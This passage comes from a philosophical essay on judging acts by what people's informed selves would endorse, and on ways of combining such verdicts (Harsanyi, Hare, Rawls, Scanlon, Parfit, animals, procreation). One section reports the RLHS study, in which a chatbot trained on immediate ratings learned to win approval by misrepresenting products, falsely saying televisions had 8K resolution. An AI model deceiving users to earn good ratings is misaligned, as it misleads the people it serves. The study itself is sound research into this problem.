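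But it also shows a gap in the idea, because when a principle conflicts with a choice, someone has to say which is the error. Participants decided against the principle in 13 per cent of cases and didn't decide in 37 per cent. Some who didn't decide were probably tired. Participants left the conflict unresolved 31 per cent of the time at their first opportunity with a given principle and 40 per cent at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. Others may have seen the conflict clearly and been content to live with it.

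An online version of the experiment, which had 500 participants and focused on independence, gives more reason for caution. When people broke this principle, they changed their choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, the same rate as when they had accepted its opposite and broken that. Online participants may have paid less attention, but many seem to have followed whatever rule was on the screen.

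The online participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 per cent against 17 per cent). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If an informed self should resemble the more careful reasoners, it isn't obvious that such a self would follow independence.

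Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They agree that people say they want to follow the principles. But they found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six principles: the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They suggest that the other principles may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

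Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the principles look too attractive. They left out the absurd opposites, used problems in which people might have a reason to break a principle, and let everyone revisit all their choices, including those that broke nothing. In one problem, a number drawn at random decides which column of this table pays out:

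| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each gamble gives a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second 38 per cent, so stochastic dominance favours the first. Its average payment is €9.78, against €9.42 for the second. But someone who takes the first gamble and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. She might give up 36 cents on average to avoid that regret.

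About a quarter of the behaviour that Herweg and colleagues observed consisted of violations they could clearly classify. Nearly 70 per cent of these were intentional, meaning the person kept breaking the principle after seeing the conflict and didn't endorse it in the end. The researchers could place about half of their participants in a clear category, and 52 per cent of those intentionally broke at least one principle.

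Anyone defining a person's informed self must therefore decide whether wanting to avoid regret is an error. A hedonist can count regret as a bad feeling and may then recommend the second gamble. An adviser who insists that the informed self must obey stochastic dominance would overrule people who understood that principle and still chose the second gamble.

These experiments concern small sums and people's own gambles. Participants revised their choices before learning what they had won, so the revised choices were better informed but not made in hindsight. Participants also didn't say how other people should treat them, and someone who is happy to let a rule pick her gamble may object if a friend uses the same rule to pick her career.

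### Ratings before and after the consequences

Developers often train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually give their ratings at the end of the conversation, before they know whether the advice was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training on ratings that take account of what happened next.

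Their main task was shopping. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three options or buy nothing. The chatbot can see what features each product has, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the result by a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement;
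- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $500 therefore scores 0.5.

During training, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. In one version, it rated the conversation immediately. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution. The simulation could run without access to what the chatbot had told the customer, so the chatbot couldn't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. With immediate ratings, the chatbot could raise its score just by raising the customer's hopes.

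Training a chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility until it was negative. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers took as a sign of regret.

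| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that approval at the time can be a poor guide to approval later, and that training on immediate approval can widen the gap between the two. The psychiatric patients' views might have changed because treatment changed the patients themselves, but a shopper who had just learned that her television lacked 8K resolution had the same requirement as before.

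The experiment also can't show what would happen if a chatbot changed what its users wanted, because the researchers assigned the requirements. A chatbot couldn't earn a good hindsight rating by persuading people that they had never needed 8K resolution. The main training used no hindsight ratings from humans, and the chatbots in it were small models whose advice had simple consequences. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

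People who didn't buy a product learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly told one of them that no product was suitable, she would still have thought its advice was sound. Her hindsight rating wouldn't reflect that she had missed out, but the true utility score would, because buying a suitable product always scores more than 0.

Both the rating and the utility score also depended mainly on whether the product met the requirement, so the experiment couldn't separate the endorsement rule from utilitarianism. To separate them, buyers would have had to learn how the chatbot had treated them as well as what they had bought. Suppose a television's listing doesn't give its resolution, and the chatbot claims that it is 8K. If the guess is right, the buyer learns only that her television meets the requirement, and has no reason to lower her rating.

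## Combining the verdicts of people who disagree

A shopper can judge by herself how a chatbot treated her, but most acts affect several people, who may disagree however well informed they are. The endorsement rule then needs a method for combining their verdicts into one decision.

Suppose a landlord can afford one improvement to a yard that three tenants share. She can build a workshop, plant a garden or mend the gate. Kate, who makes furniture, badly wants the workshop, but the noise would bother Luis a lot and Marek a little. Luis and Marek would like a garden, which would take the space where Kate keeps her timber. All three would mildly like the gate mended. The table shows how strongly each tenant's informed self approves or disapproves of each act, with doing nothing as zero. We assume for now that a 5 from one tenant means the same as a 5 from another.

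| Act | Kate | Luis | Marek | Sum | Largest loss compared with doing nothing | Largest shortfall from a tenant's own best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: workshop | 20 | −6 | −2 | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| B: garden | −8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| C: gate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

### Four rules for the landlord

If the landlord adds the scores, she builds the workshop. Adding requires a common unit, so that Luis's 6 points of annoyance cancel 6 of Kate's 20 points. If Kate's scores were double what they should be, the corrected totals would be 2 for the workshop, 7 for the garden and 4 for the gate, and the landlord should plant the garden. She needs to know how much each tenant would gain or lose, but not which tenant is better off overall.

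If the tenants vote on the options two at a time, the garden wins every vote by two to one. Majority voting uses only the order in which each person ranks the options, so it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people prefer them, and the garden would still win if the workshop were worth 2,000 to Kate. Voting can also fail to produce a winner. If Kate ranked the options A, B, C, Luis ranked them B, C, A, and Marek ranked them C, A, B, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A.

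Only the gate has everyone's approval. A unanimity rule requires just a yes or no from each person, but its outcome depends on the starting point. Kate can't get the workshop built because Luis and Marek object, but if it were already there, they couldn't get it removed because Kate would object.

The landlord could instead look for the act that leaves the smallest complaint. She would have to compare one tenant's loss with another's, but never add them up. If she measures complaints against doing nothing, she mends the gate, which leaves nobody with a complaint. Doing nothing also leaves nobody with a complaint, but everyone prefers the gate. If she measures complaints against each tenant's best option, she builds the workshop, because mending the gate would leave Kate 18 points short of her best option, while the workshop leaves Luis only 11 short of his.

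Oddly, under the second measure, adding an option that nobody would seriously propose can reverse which of two other actions is right. Suppose the landlord could also give the whole yard to Luis's dogs, which would be worth 15 to Luis, −100 to Kate and 0 to Marek. This raises Luis's complaint about the workshop from 11 to 21, so the landlord should now mend the gate. Before the option was added, the workshop was right and the gate was wrong, so the reversal breaks Brown's dominance condition.

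### Hare's argument for adding

R. M. Hare thought that anyone who reasons morally and fully understands other people's wishes will end up adding them. Rabinowicz sets out the argument with a teacher who wants to cycle to work on a sunny day while two students, John and Mary, wait for him. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4. They would rather he drove, with strengths of 3 and 2. The argument has four steps:

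1. A moral judgement applies to every case of the same kind. If the teacher judges that he ought to cycle, he must also accept this for the imaginary cases in which he is John or Mary.
2. He imagines being John, with John's character and wishes as well as his circumstances, and then does the same for Mary.
3. Once he fully knows what he would want in John's place, he comes to have an equally strong preference, now, about what should happen to him in that case. Rabinowicz calls this principle Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it followed from the meaning of "I", because to think of someone as me is partly to take that person's side.
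4. The teacher now has three preferences, +4, −3 and −2, and weighs them as he would weigh conflicting wishes of his own. They add up to −1, so he should drive.

Hare assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared. Rabinowicz also doubts the third step. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make me want pain to occur in the case where I am a sadist. We could restrict the principle to preferences that aren't corrupt, but then we would need a way to tell which ones are.

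Even if we accept the third step, the fourth doesn't follow. Rabinowicz credits this objection to G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson, and calls it the No-Conflict Problem. Someone torn between a film and a book has conflicting wishes about the same evening, but the teacher's three preferences are about three different cases, and in two of them he is somebody else. If he cycles today, he satisfies his preference about the actual case without frustrating his preferences about the two imaginary ones.

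One possible fix is for the teacher to take each preference in turn and check whether he can extend it to all the cases. This works with one student, because the stronger preference wins. With two students it gives the wrong answer. The teacher's preference has a strength of 4, which outweighs John's 3 in one case and Mary's 2 in the other, but the method never adds the students' preferences together to weigh them against his.

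Persson suggested that the teacher should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he drives. But Hare wanted to show what follows from knowing all the facts, and here the teacher ignores one of them. Rabinowicz adds that pretending to accept the premises only lets us pretend to accept the conclusion.

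Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the teacher should replace his three preferences with a single preference for all three cases, while changing them as little as possible. If the new preference has strength x, he could choose x to minimise

(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)².

The answer is the average, −1/3, so he again drives. This result depends on squaring the changes. If he minimises the plain sum of the changes, x is the middle value, −2. If he minimises the largest single change, x is halfway between the extremes, at +½, and he cycles.

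The choice of measure matters for the landlord too. The tenants' scores for the workshop are 20, −6 and −2. Their average is 4, which favours building, but the middle value is −2, which is against it. With an odd number of people, the middle value is always on the side of the majority. So one way of measuring change leads to utilitarianism and another to majority voting. Rabinowicz admits he can't explain why the utilitarian answer comes from the squared measure, which seems to promote fairness because it penalises large departures most.

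Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz that the teacher could extend all three preferences to every case at once. Each preference would become a moral consideration with some weight, such as "don't cycle, in so far as John would mind". The considerations would then conflict, and the teacher could add them up. This is close to what Hare had in mind, but Rabinowicz doesn't see what justifies turning each preference into a moral consideration.

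Zeno Vendler denies that there is a gap to fill. He argues that when the teacher imagines being John, he imagines the same situation from another perspective, so his preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this undermines the third step. The teacher adopts the preferences he would have in other circumstances because he cares about himself. If he is really imagining being John, concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt John's preferences. Hare therefore describes one way a thoughtful person might come to add up everyone's preferences, but rationality does not require anyone to reason that way.

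### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used assumptions about risk to argue for adding people's utilities together. His argument relies on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, including the independence principle from the experiments on choice, we can give each outcome a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. For example, if Kate is indifferent between getting the gate for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the workshop and a 90 per cent chance of nothing, then the workshop is worth ten times as much to her as the gate.

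Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state Harsanyi's result for a set of lotteries, which are gambles with known chances. It has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences among the lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements.
- So does the social ranking, which orders the lotteries from better to worse overall.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking places them level. This is called Pareto indifference.

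Let v_i(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p, and V(p) the social value of p. The theorem is that, for some fixed numbers a_1, …, a_n and b,

V(p) = a_1v_1(p) + a_2v_2(p) + … + a_nv_n(p) + b.

The weights a_i can all be positive if we also assume that one lottery is better than another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

The proof starts from Pareto indifference. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so they have the same social value. Social value therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries offer, and the second condition requires the social value to be halfway too. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. A function that preserves all such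 averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant, so social value is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant.

Suppose the tenants' scores are their utilities, and the landlord tosses a coin to choose between the workshop and the garden. The tenants' expected utilities are 6, −0.5 and 2, which add up to 7.5, halfway between the two options' totals of 12 and 3. A landlord who considered only the tenant who expects to do worst would score the workshop at −6, the garden at −8 and the toss at −0.5. She would rank the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which the second condition forbids.

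Anyone who rejects adding utilities must therefore reject one of the conditions. Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967, arguing that a society may reasonably prefer a coin toss to either result because the toss gives everyone a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from losing without one, and should have its own utility.

The Pareto condition is also open to doubt. Suppose two people can have 4 units each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both prefer the toss, since each expects 5, but it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the condition in such cases. The endorsement rule raises a further problem, because if the two informed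 selves know how the coin will land, the one who would lose objects. Harsanyi's argument therefore applies to informed selves only if they know the odds but not the results.

### Whether Harsanyi's sum is utilitarian

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it was about utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, while Harsanyi adds up numbers that describe how people choose among gambles. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) summarises the objection, which Weymark had helped to make precise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about how people rank gambles, but Harsanyi's conclusion depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

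Adding up welfare and adding up utility can rank options differently if people are cautious. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. One option gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A classical utilitarian prefers the first, because its total welfare is 100 rather than 72. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the second higher, because its utilities add up to 12 rather than 10. His formula thus gives extra weight to welfare gains for people who have little.

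Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by asking whether a utilitarian who adds welfare could accept Harsanyi's conditions. In this example she couldn't. Each of the two people is indifferent between 25 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, because the expected square root of welfare is 5 either way. If both face the same coin toss, Pareto indifference requires the social ranking to be indifferent too. But the utilitarian prefers the toss, because it gives an expected total of 100 units instead of 50.

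The utilitarian could avoid this by being cautious about the total as well. If she judges by the square root of the total, she is indifferent too. But if only one person faces the gamble and the other has 100 units either way, her method favours the gamble even though both people are still indifferent. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's situations vary enough, such a utilitarian can meet all the conditions only if each person's welfare and utility are the same up to a choice of scale. A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore also accept that people's choices among gambles show how large their gains in welfare are.

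Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. Bentham told his readers to add up well-being but gave no argument for doing so, and Mill gave hardly any. Greaves tentatively suggests that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be exactly twice another. If so, Harsanyi was free to give the idea a precise meaning, and Sen's objection is only about how to use a word.

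This dispute matters less for the endorsement rule, which needs a measure of how strongly people approve rather than how well their lives go. The gambles Kate would accept are a reasonable guide to how much she wants the workshop, though they would mislead the landlord if she hated taking risks.

The weights are a bigger problem. Each person's utilities have their own arbitrary unit, and the theorem doesn't specify how to convert between these units. If Kate's weight is one half and everyone else's is 1, the landlord should plant the garden. Weymark therefore calls Harsanyi's rules "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991). Greaves accepts this criticism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their own proof doesn't determine the weights.

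### Comparing strengths through extended preferences

Harsanyi also proposed a way to compare people. He imagined an observer who must choose for everyone and has an equal chance of being anyone in society. To choose, the observer has to decide whether it is better to be Kate with a workshop or Luis with a garden.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines whether "extended preferences" can provide a common scale for comparing people's well-being. In its example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have an extended preference between being herself, with her own tastes, and eating meat, and being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. Greaves and Lederman think such a preference makes sense, though some philosophers doubt it because Makena couldn't be Laurence. They point out that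 a sick person can prefer being well while knowing that she won't recover, and that John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences would provide a single scale. Harsanyi thought everyone did, because people's tastes have causes, and once the description of each life includes those causes, everyone will rank the lives the same way. Greaves and Lederman use an example from John Broome to show why this doesn't follow. Olga values understanding and prefers the life of an academic, while Neil values money and prefers the life of a banker. After hearing what caused each person's tastes, Olga would still rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking, because the causes that made her value understanding also shaped her opinion of both lives.

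If fully informed people can disagree like this, anyone who wants to base comparisons on extended preferences faces three unattractive options. The first is to allow Olga's preferences to conflict with Neil's even about Neil's own life. She might think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated if she had them. But then the rankings can form a cycle. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer world w to world z for themselves. Everyone, including both of them, would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w, and would rather be Neil in z than Olga in w. If we respect all these preferences, Olga is better off in w than in z, Olga in z is better off than Neil in w, Neil is better off in w than in z, and Neil in z is better off than Olga in w.

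The second option requires that informed people never prefer a worse life to a better one, but lets them disagree otherwise. A single dissenter then makes two lives incomparable. If one person in a country thinks education makes a life worse, we can't conclude that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical life without education.

The third option is to require complete agreement. What a fully informed Robert would want would then depend on what Sarah would want, even if he had no interest in her. The account also becomes circular, because a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

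Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives. One is to score each option by its place in each person's ranking. If the landlord gives each tenant's favourite 4 points, the next 3, and so on, the garden and the gate tie at 9, while the workshop ties with doing nothing at 6. This provides a common scale, but it doesn't reflect that Kate wants the workshop far more than anything else. The other is to accept that some people want things more than others do, as when one child wants a second scoop of ice cream more than another does. If there are facts about who wants something more, the landlord can add the scores, but she still has to find out what those facts are.

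### The case against adding

A common scale would make adding possible, but it wouldn't show that adding is right. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls objected that utilitarians take a way of choosing that suits one person and apply it to a whole society. Kate can sensibly put up with a month of building noise to have a workshop afterwards, because she gets the benefit, but Luis would be putting up with the noise for somebody else's workshop. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. Hare does what Rawls objects to, because he tries to turn a conflict between people into a conflict within one person.

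Liberty Fund's *A Critique of Preferentism* makes a related objection to preference utilitarianism. To add preferences up, we have to treat them as separate from the people who have them. But people form their preferences, review them and may give them up. If we respect preferences because we respect people, it is strange to override a person whenever doing so would raise the total.

Utilitarians can reply that they recognize Luis and Kate as separate people. Whatever the landlord does, somebody loses, and leaving the yard as it is denies Kate something she wants much more than Luis wants quiet. On the utilitarian view, counting everyone's gains and losses equally is how to treat separate people fairly.

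Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls denied that people who don't know their own place in society should assume an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If the tenants' scores measured how well off each would end up, his principle would favour the gate. However, he meant it for a society's main institutions, not for a landlord's choice about a yard.

T. M. Scanlon applies a similar concern to individual acts. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person may reject a principle because of what it would do to someone in her position, but not because of the combined losses of many people. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the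 broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Suppose this would spare Jones 1,000 units of suffering, and each of a million viewers would lose 0.01 units of enjoyment. The viewers' losses add up to 10,000 units, so a utilitarian who ignored further effects would leave Jones there until the match was over. Scanlon thinks the staff should free him, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

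Comparing complaints doesn't always favour people who object to the utilitarian choice. If the tenants compare what each of them would lose under the different options, Kate has the largest complaint unless she gets the workshop. Scanlon also lets the strength of a complaint depend on how badly off the person already is, so the answer might change if Luis were ill and Kate were rich.

Scanlon's view depends on what people could reasonably reject, while the endorsement rule depends on what their informed selves would reject. A football fan who knew all about Jones's pain might still object to interrupting the match to help him. Scanlon can dismiss this objection as unreasonable, but he needs a standard of reasonableness that doesn't come from the fan.

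Derek Parfit made a similar change to the idea of consent. In *On What Matters* (2011), he defends the principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they couldn't rationally consent. His example is a rescuer who can save either White's life or Grey's leg. If Grey's actual consent were necessary, he could refuse and White would die. But Parfit thinks Grey could rationally agree to lose his leg so that a stranger can live, while White couldn't rationally agree to die so that Grey can keep his leg. The rescuer should therefore save White.

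Unlike a rule of unanimity, this principle doesn't let a single objection block every act. Luis could rationally accept the workshop even if he would rather not have it. But Grey's informed self may still care more about his leg than about White, and the rescuer would then be acting against Grey's verdict. Parfit also argued that the only principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to follow are the ones that would make things go best. If he is right, starting from what people could accept leads to a form of consequentialism, though not necessarily one that adds up welfare.

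### When numbers matter

Views that compare complaints one at a time have trouble when the complaints are equally serious. Suppose a doctor has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. Most people think she should save the five, but the one patient's complaint about dying is as strong as any of theirs. John Taurek accepted in 1977 that the doctor has no obligation to save the five, and said he would toss a coin.

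Scanlon tried to explain, without adding people's claims together, why a doctor who can save only one of two groups should save the larger. If one person is on each side, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the doctor still tosses a coin, that person can complain that her life has made no difference to the decision. Her claim should therefore break the tie. Critics reply that her claim wins only when combined with the claim of the other person on her side, which still looks like adding claims together.

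Breaking ties also isn't enough. Suppose the doctor can either save one person's life or prevent a thousand people from losing both legs. Losing both legs isn't as bad as dying, so there is no tie to break, and the doctor would have to save the one life. Some philosophers would let her add up smaller losses if they are serious enough compared with the larger one. A thousand people's legs could then outweigh a life, but a million football fans still couldn't outweigh Jones.

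The compromise can produce another circle. Preventing many lost legs might be better than saving one life, and preventing a vast number of broken fingers might be better than preventing those lost legs. If a broken finger is too minor to count against a death, saving the life is still better than preventing any number of broken fingers. A utilitarian avoids the circle by accepting that enough broken fingers outweigh a death.

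Liberty Fund allows that numbers sometimes count. A person may find it easier to accept a sacrifice that prevents the world from ending than one that raises national income by a few million dollars. Numbers can also affect the verdicts themselves, before anyone combines them, because people's informed selves may care how many are helped. The patient who needs the whole drug might approve of giving it to the other five. But if he wants to live and doesn't care about the others, someone still has to decide whether five verdicts outweigh his. A majority vote would save the five, but it would also favour curing five headaches over saving one life.

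### Malicious preferences

Joe Carlsmith imagines sadists scattered across the universe who all want someone to suffer in a particular patch of desert. They will never see the place or learn what happens there. Suppose the victim's objection has a strength of a million and each sadist's wish has a strength of 1. With two million sadists, their combined wishes outweigh the victim's objection, so adding up preferences favours the suffering.

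A hedonist would ignore these sadists, because they get no pleasure from events they never hear about. A preference utilitarian counts them unless there is a reason to leave them out, as does an endorsement rule that adds up the verdicts of everyone who has a wish about the act.

Other ways of combining verdicts only partly help. A majority vote does worse than adding them up, since two sadists can outvote one victim. Unanimity lets the victim veto the suffering, but once the suffering has begun, a single sadist can veto a rescue. Comparing complaints protects the victim as long as no sadist wants the suffering more than the victim wants to avoid it, which the idea of a preference doesn't guarantee.

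Harsanyi based his own theory on preferences but proposed excluding those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help him hurt another. A sadist would remain a member of the moral community, and his other preferences would still count.

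Robert Goodin defended this kind of filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). People often have preferences about their own preferences. A spiteful person may wish that he weren't spiteful, and if we leave out his spite, we follow what he wants at a deeper level. Goodin also argued that we respect people's preferences because we respect people, which gives us no reason to satisfy preferences that show contempt for them.

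Goodin's first argument doesn't apply to a sadist who is content to be one. As with Railton's A+, making him better informed wouldn't necessarily make him kinder. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill and Goodin's appeal to respect do apply to him, but both rest on moral standards he doesn't share. A utilitarian who measures welfare by preferences may have chosen that measure to avoid imposing such standards on people.

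Carlsmith makes the difficulty clearer by changing what the crowd wants. Suppose many beings want the desert turned into paperclips, and one conservationist badly wants it to stay as it is. If we look only at whose preferences conflict and how strong they are, this case is the same as the sadists' case. Someone who would let the crowd win here but not there must be relying on something other than preferences, such as the badness of suffering. Deciding which preferences are malicious also requires something other than preferences. A victim's family may want a murderer to suffer in prison, and it isn't obvious whether this is malice or a wish for justice.

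One way to avoid judging the content of people's wishes is to ignore all wishes about what happens to others. Ronald Dworkin proposed something like this when he distinguished "external" preferences, about what others should have, from "personal" ones. This rule would exclude the sadists' wishes without calling them cruel, but it would also exclude Bob's wish for Sally to have the pleasure.

The endorsement rule could instead consult people only about how an act treats them. The distant sadists would then have no verdict, because nobody is doing anything to them. It is harder to exclude a sadist who lives beside the desert and would be miserable if a rescue spoiled his view, because the rescue does make his life worse. A hedonist has to count his misery too.

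## Animals, infants and people the act creates

A mouse or a newborn baby can't judge an action, so the endorsement rule has no verdict from them to combine with those of the others affected.

Asking what a better informed mouse would endorse doesn't help much. A laboratory mouse might need an injection that hurts now but prevents a painful infection next week. To approve of the injection, the informed mouse would have to understand infection and be able to think about next week. A mouse that understood these things might also resent its cage and dread dying. Rosati worried that a tactless woman's informed self would be too different from her to speak for her, and the difference between an informed mouse and the actual mouse would be far greater.

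### Verdicts for creatures that cannot judge

One answer is to treat a creature's feelings as its verdict. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain. The mouse presumably never thinks "I wish this pain would stop", but the pain still matters to it, so he counts its aversion as an implicit preference. He thinks that even for people, the brain's response during an experience should arguably count for more than their predictions beforehand or memories afterwards.

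Tomasik compares the brain to an electorate whose parts vote for different actions. This helps with an imaginary pig that wants above all to be tortured, although the torture is agony. If the signal is reversed between the parts of its brain that feel and the parts that control its behaviour, the pig's behaviour misrepresents most of the votes, and we should stop the torture. But the same method could overrule people. Your neurons might on balance vote for a kick in the knee in return for a day at an amusement park, even though you refuse. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should force the kick on you.

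Michael St. Jules uses a broader idea, "ways of caring", which includes pleasure, distress, desire, approval and disapproval, and perhaps dispositions to have them. He stresses that these attitudes are usually about something. When a cow and her calf are distressed at being apart, a drug might calm them, but he would reunite them because they care about each other. A hedonist would have no reason to prefer reuniting them if the drug made them feel just as good.

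Attitudes like these can show what an animal wants to happen, but they rarely show what it thinks of how someone treats it. Lonnie's informed self could object to Maria's lie even though the water cured him, but a dog whose owner hides a pill in a piece of cheese presumably has no attitude towards deception. If the endorsement rule adds up animals' attitudes to what happens to them, it gives the same answers as a preference utilitarianism that counts those attitudes.

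Judging the injection also requires a comparison that the mouse never makes. If the mouse dislikes the needle with a strength of 3 and would dislike the infection with a strength of 10, the injection spares it a net 7 units of distress. But the mouse has no view about trading one for the other, so whoever does the subtraction is judging what is good for the mouse.

Another answer is to appoint a trustee, such as a parent who decides whether a baby should have a painful operation. The trustee could try to predict what the child will say as an adult, but the operation may affect that verdict, as it might with Stevie's implant. A mouse, or a baby who will die within the year, will never give a verdict. The trustee could instead choose whatever is best for the baby, but that requires a theory of welfare. Shemmer likewise argued that telling informed selves to be benevolent doesn't explain what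 is good for anyone.

The endorsement rule seems to need a separate account of welfare for creatures that can't judge an action. It would then rely on verdicts for most adults and on welfare for mice and infants, which creates a new problem when the two groups' interests conflict. If patients approve of a drug trial that hurts mice, someone must decide how much human approval outweighs a given amount of mouse pain. Utilitarians also have to compare people with mice, but they consider welfare for both.

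### Preferences without consciousness

If an aversion can count without any judgement behind it, it isn't obvious which things to exclude. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees "prefers" the room to be at that temperature. Like an animal, it senses its surroundings and acts to maintain a steady state, so he is willing to give it an extremely small weight. He would still rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. The blogger niplav (2023), who rejects preference utilitarianism, objects that if behaviour alone reveals preferences, then every physical system has them, and any system in equilibrium has apparently had its preferences satisfied.

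Carlsmith's Clippy is a harder case because it is much more sophisticated than a thermostat. Carlsmith struggled to justify caring about a conscious Clippy but not an unconscious paperclip factory.

He is also unsure that preferences are anything deep. If attributing them is only a convenient way to predict behaviour, then viruses, corporations and forest fires may have them too. Measures such as brain size don't settle which things have preferences, because they seem more relevant to how conscious something is than to whether it wants anything. One possible reply is that consciousness gives a creature a perspective we can imagine taking, and that feeling things as good or bad drives any preference worth satisfying.

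On St. Jules's view, a being must be conscious to count, but it need not feel pleasure or pain. A robot that consciously disapproved of something would count even if it never felt sad about it. A hedonist would ignore both the robot and the factory.

The endorsement rule has to count a mouse but not a thermostat. Neither counts if the rule requires the ability to make judgements, and both count if it requires only a tendency to avoid certain states. Requiring consciousness gives the result most people want, but we can't justify that requirement by what anyone would endorse, because we need it before we know whose endorsement counts.

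### Nobody there to object

Some decisions determine whether there will be a baby at all, unlike the doctor's decision whether to operate on a baby who already exists. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer considers two such choices. In the first, we choose whether to create Joy, who would be happy, and in the second, whether to create Misery, who would be miserable. Neither choice affects anyone else.

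| | If we create her | If we don't |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Joy approves | Nobody is there to object |
| Misery | Misery disapproves | Nobody is there to approve |

Many people think it would be wrong to create Misery but not wrong to decline to create Joy. Philosophers call this the procreative asymmetry. A possible explanation is that, as the table shows, only creating Misery leaves anyone with a complaint.

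Spencer argues that Misery can prefer never to have existed, although she would not have been there to benefit. Spencer's reason is that a living person can prefer a world without her in it, even though she would have no preferences in that world.

The explanation relies on actualism. As *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines it, this is the view that only people who have existed, do exist or will exist give us moral reasons. It has two main versions, which the philosopher Caspar Hare distinguished:

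- **Weak actualism** judges each act by the interests of the people who would exist if we did it.
- **Strong actualism** judges every available act by the interests of the people who exist given what we actually do.

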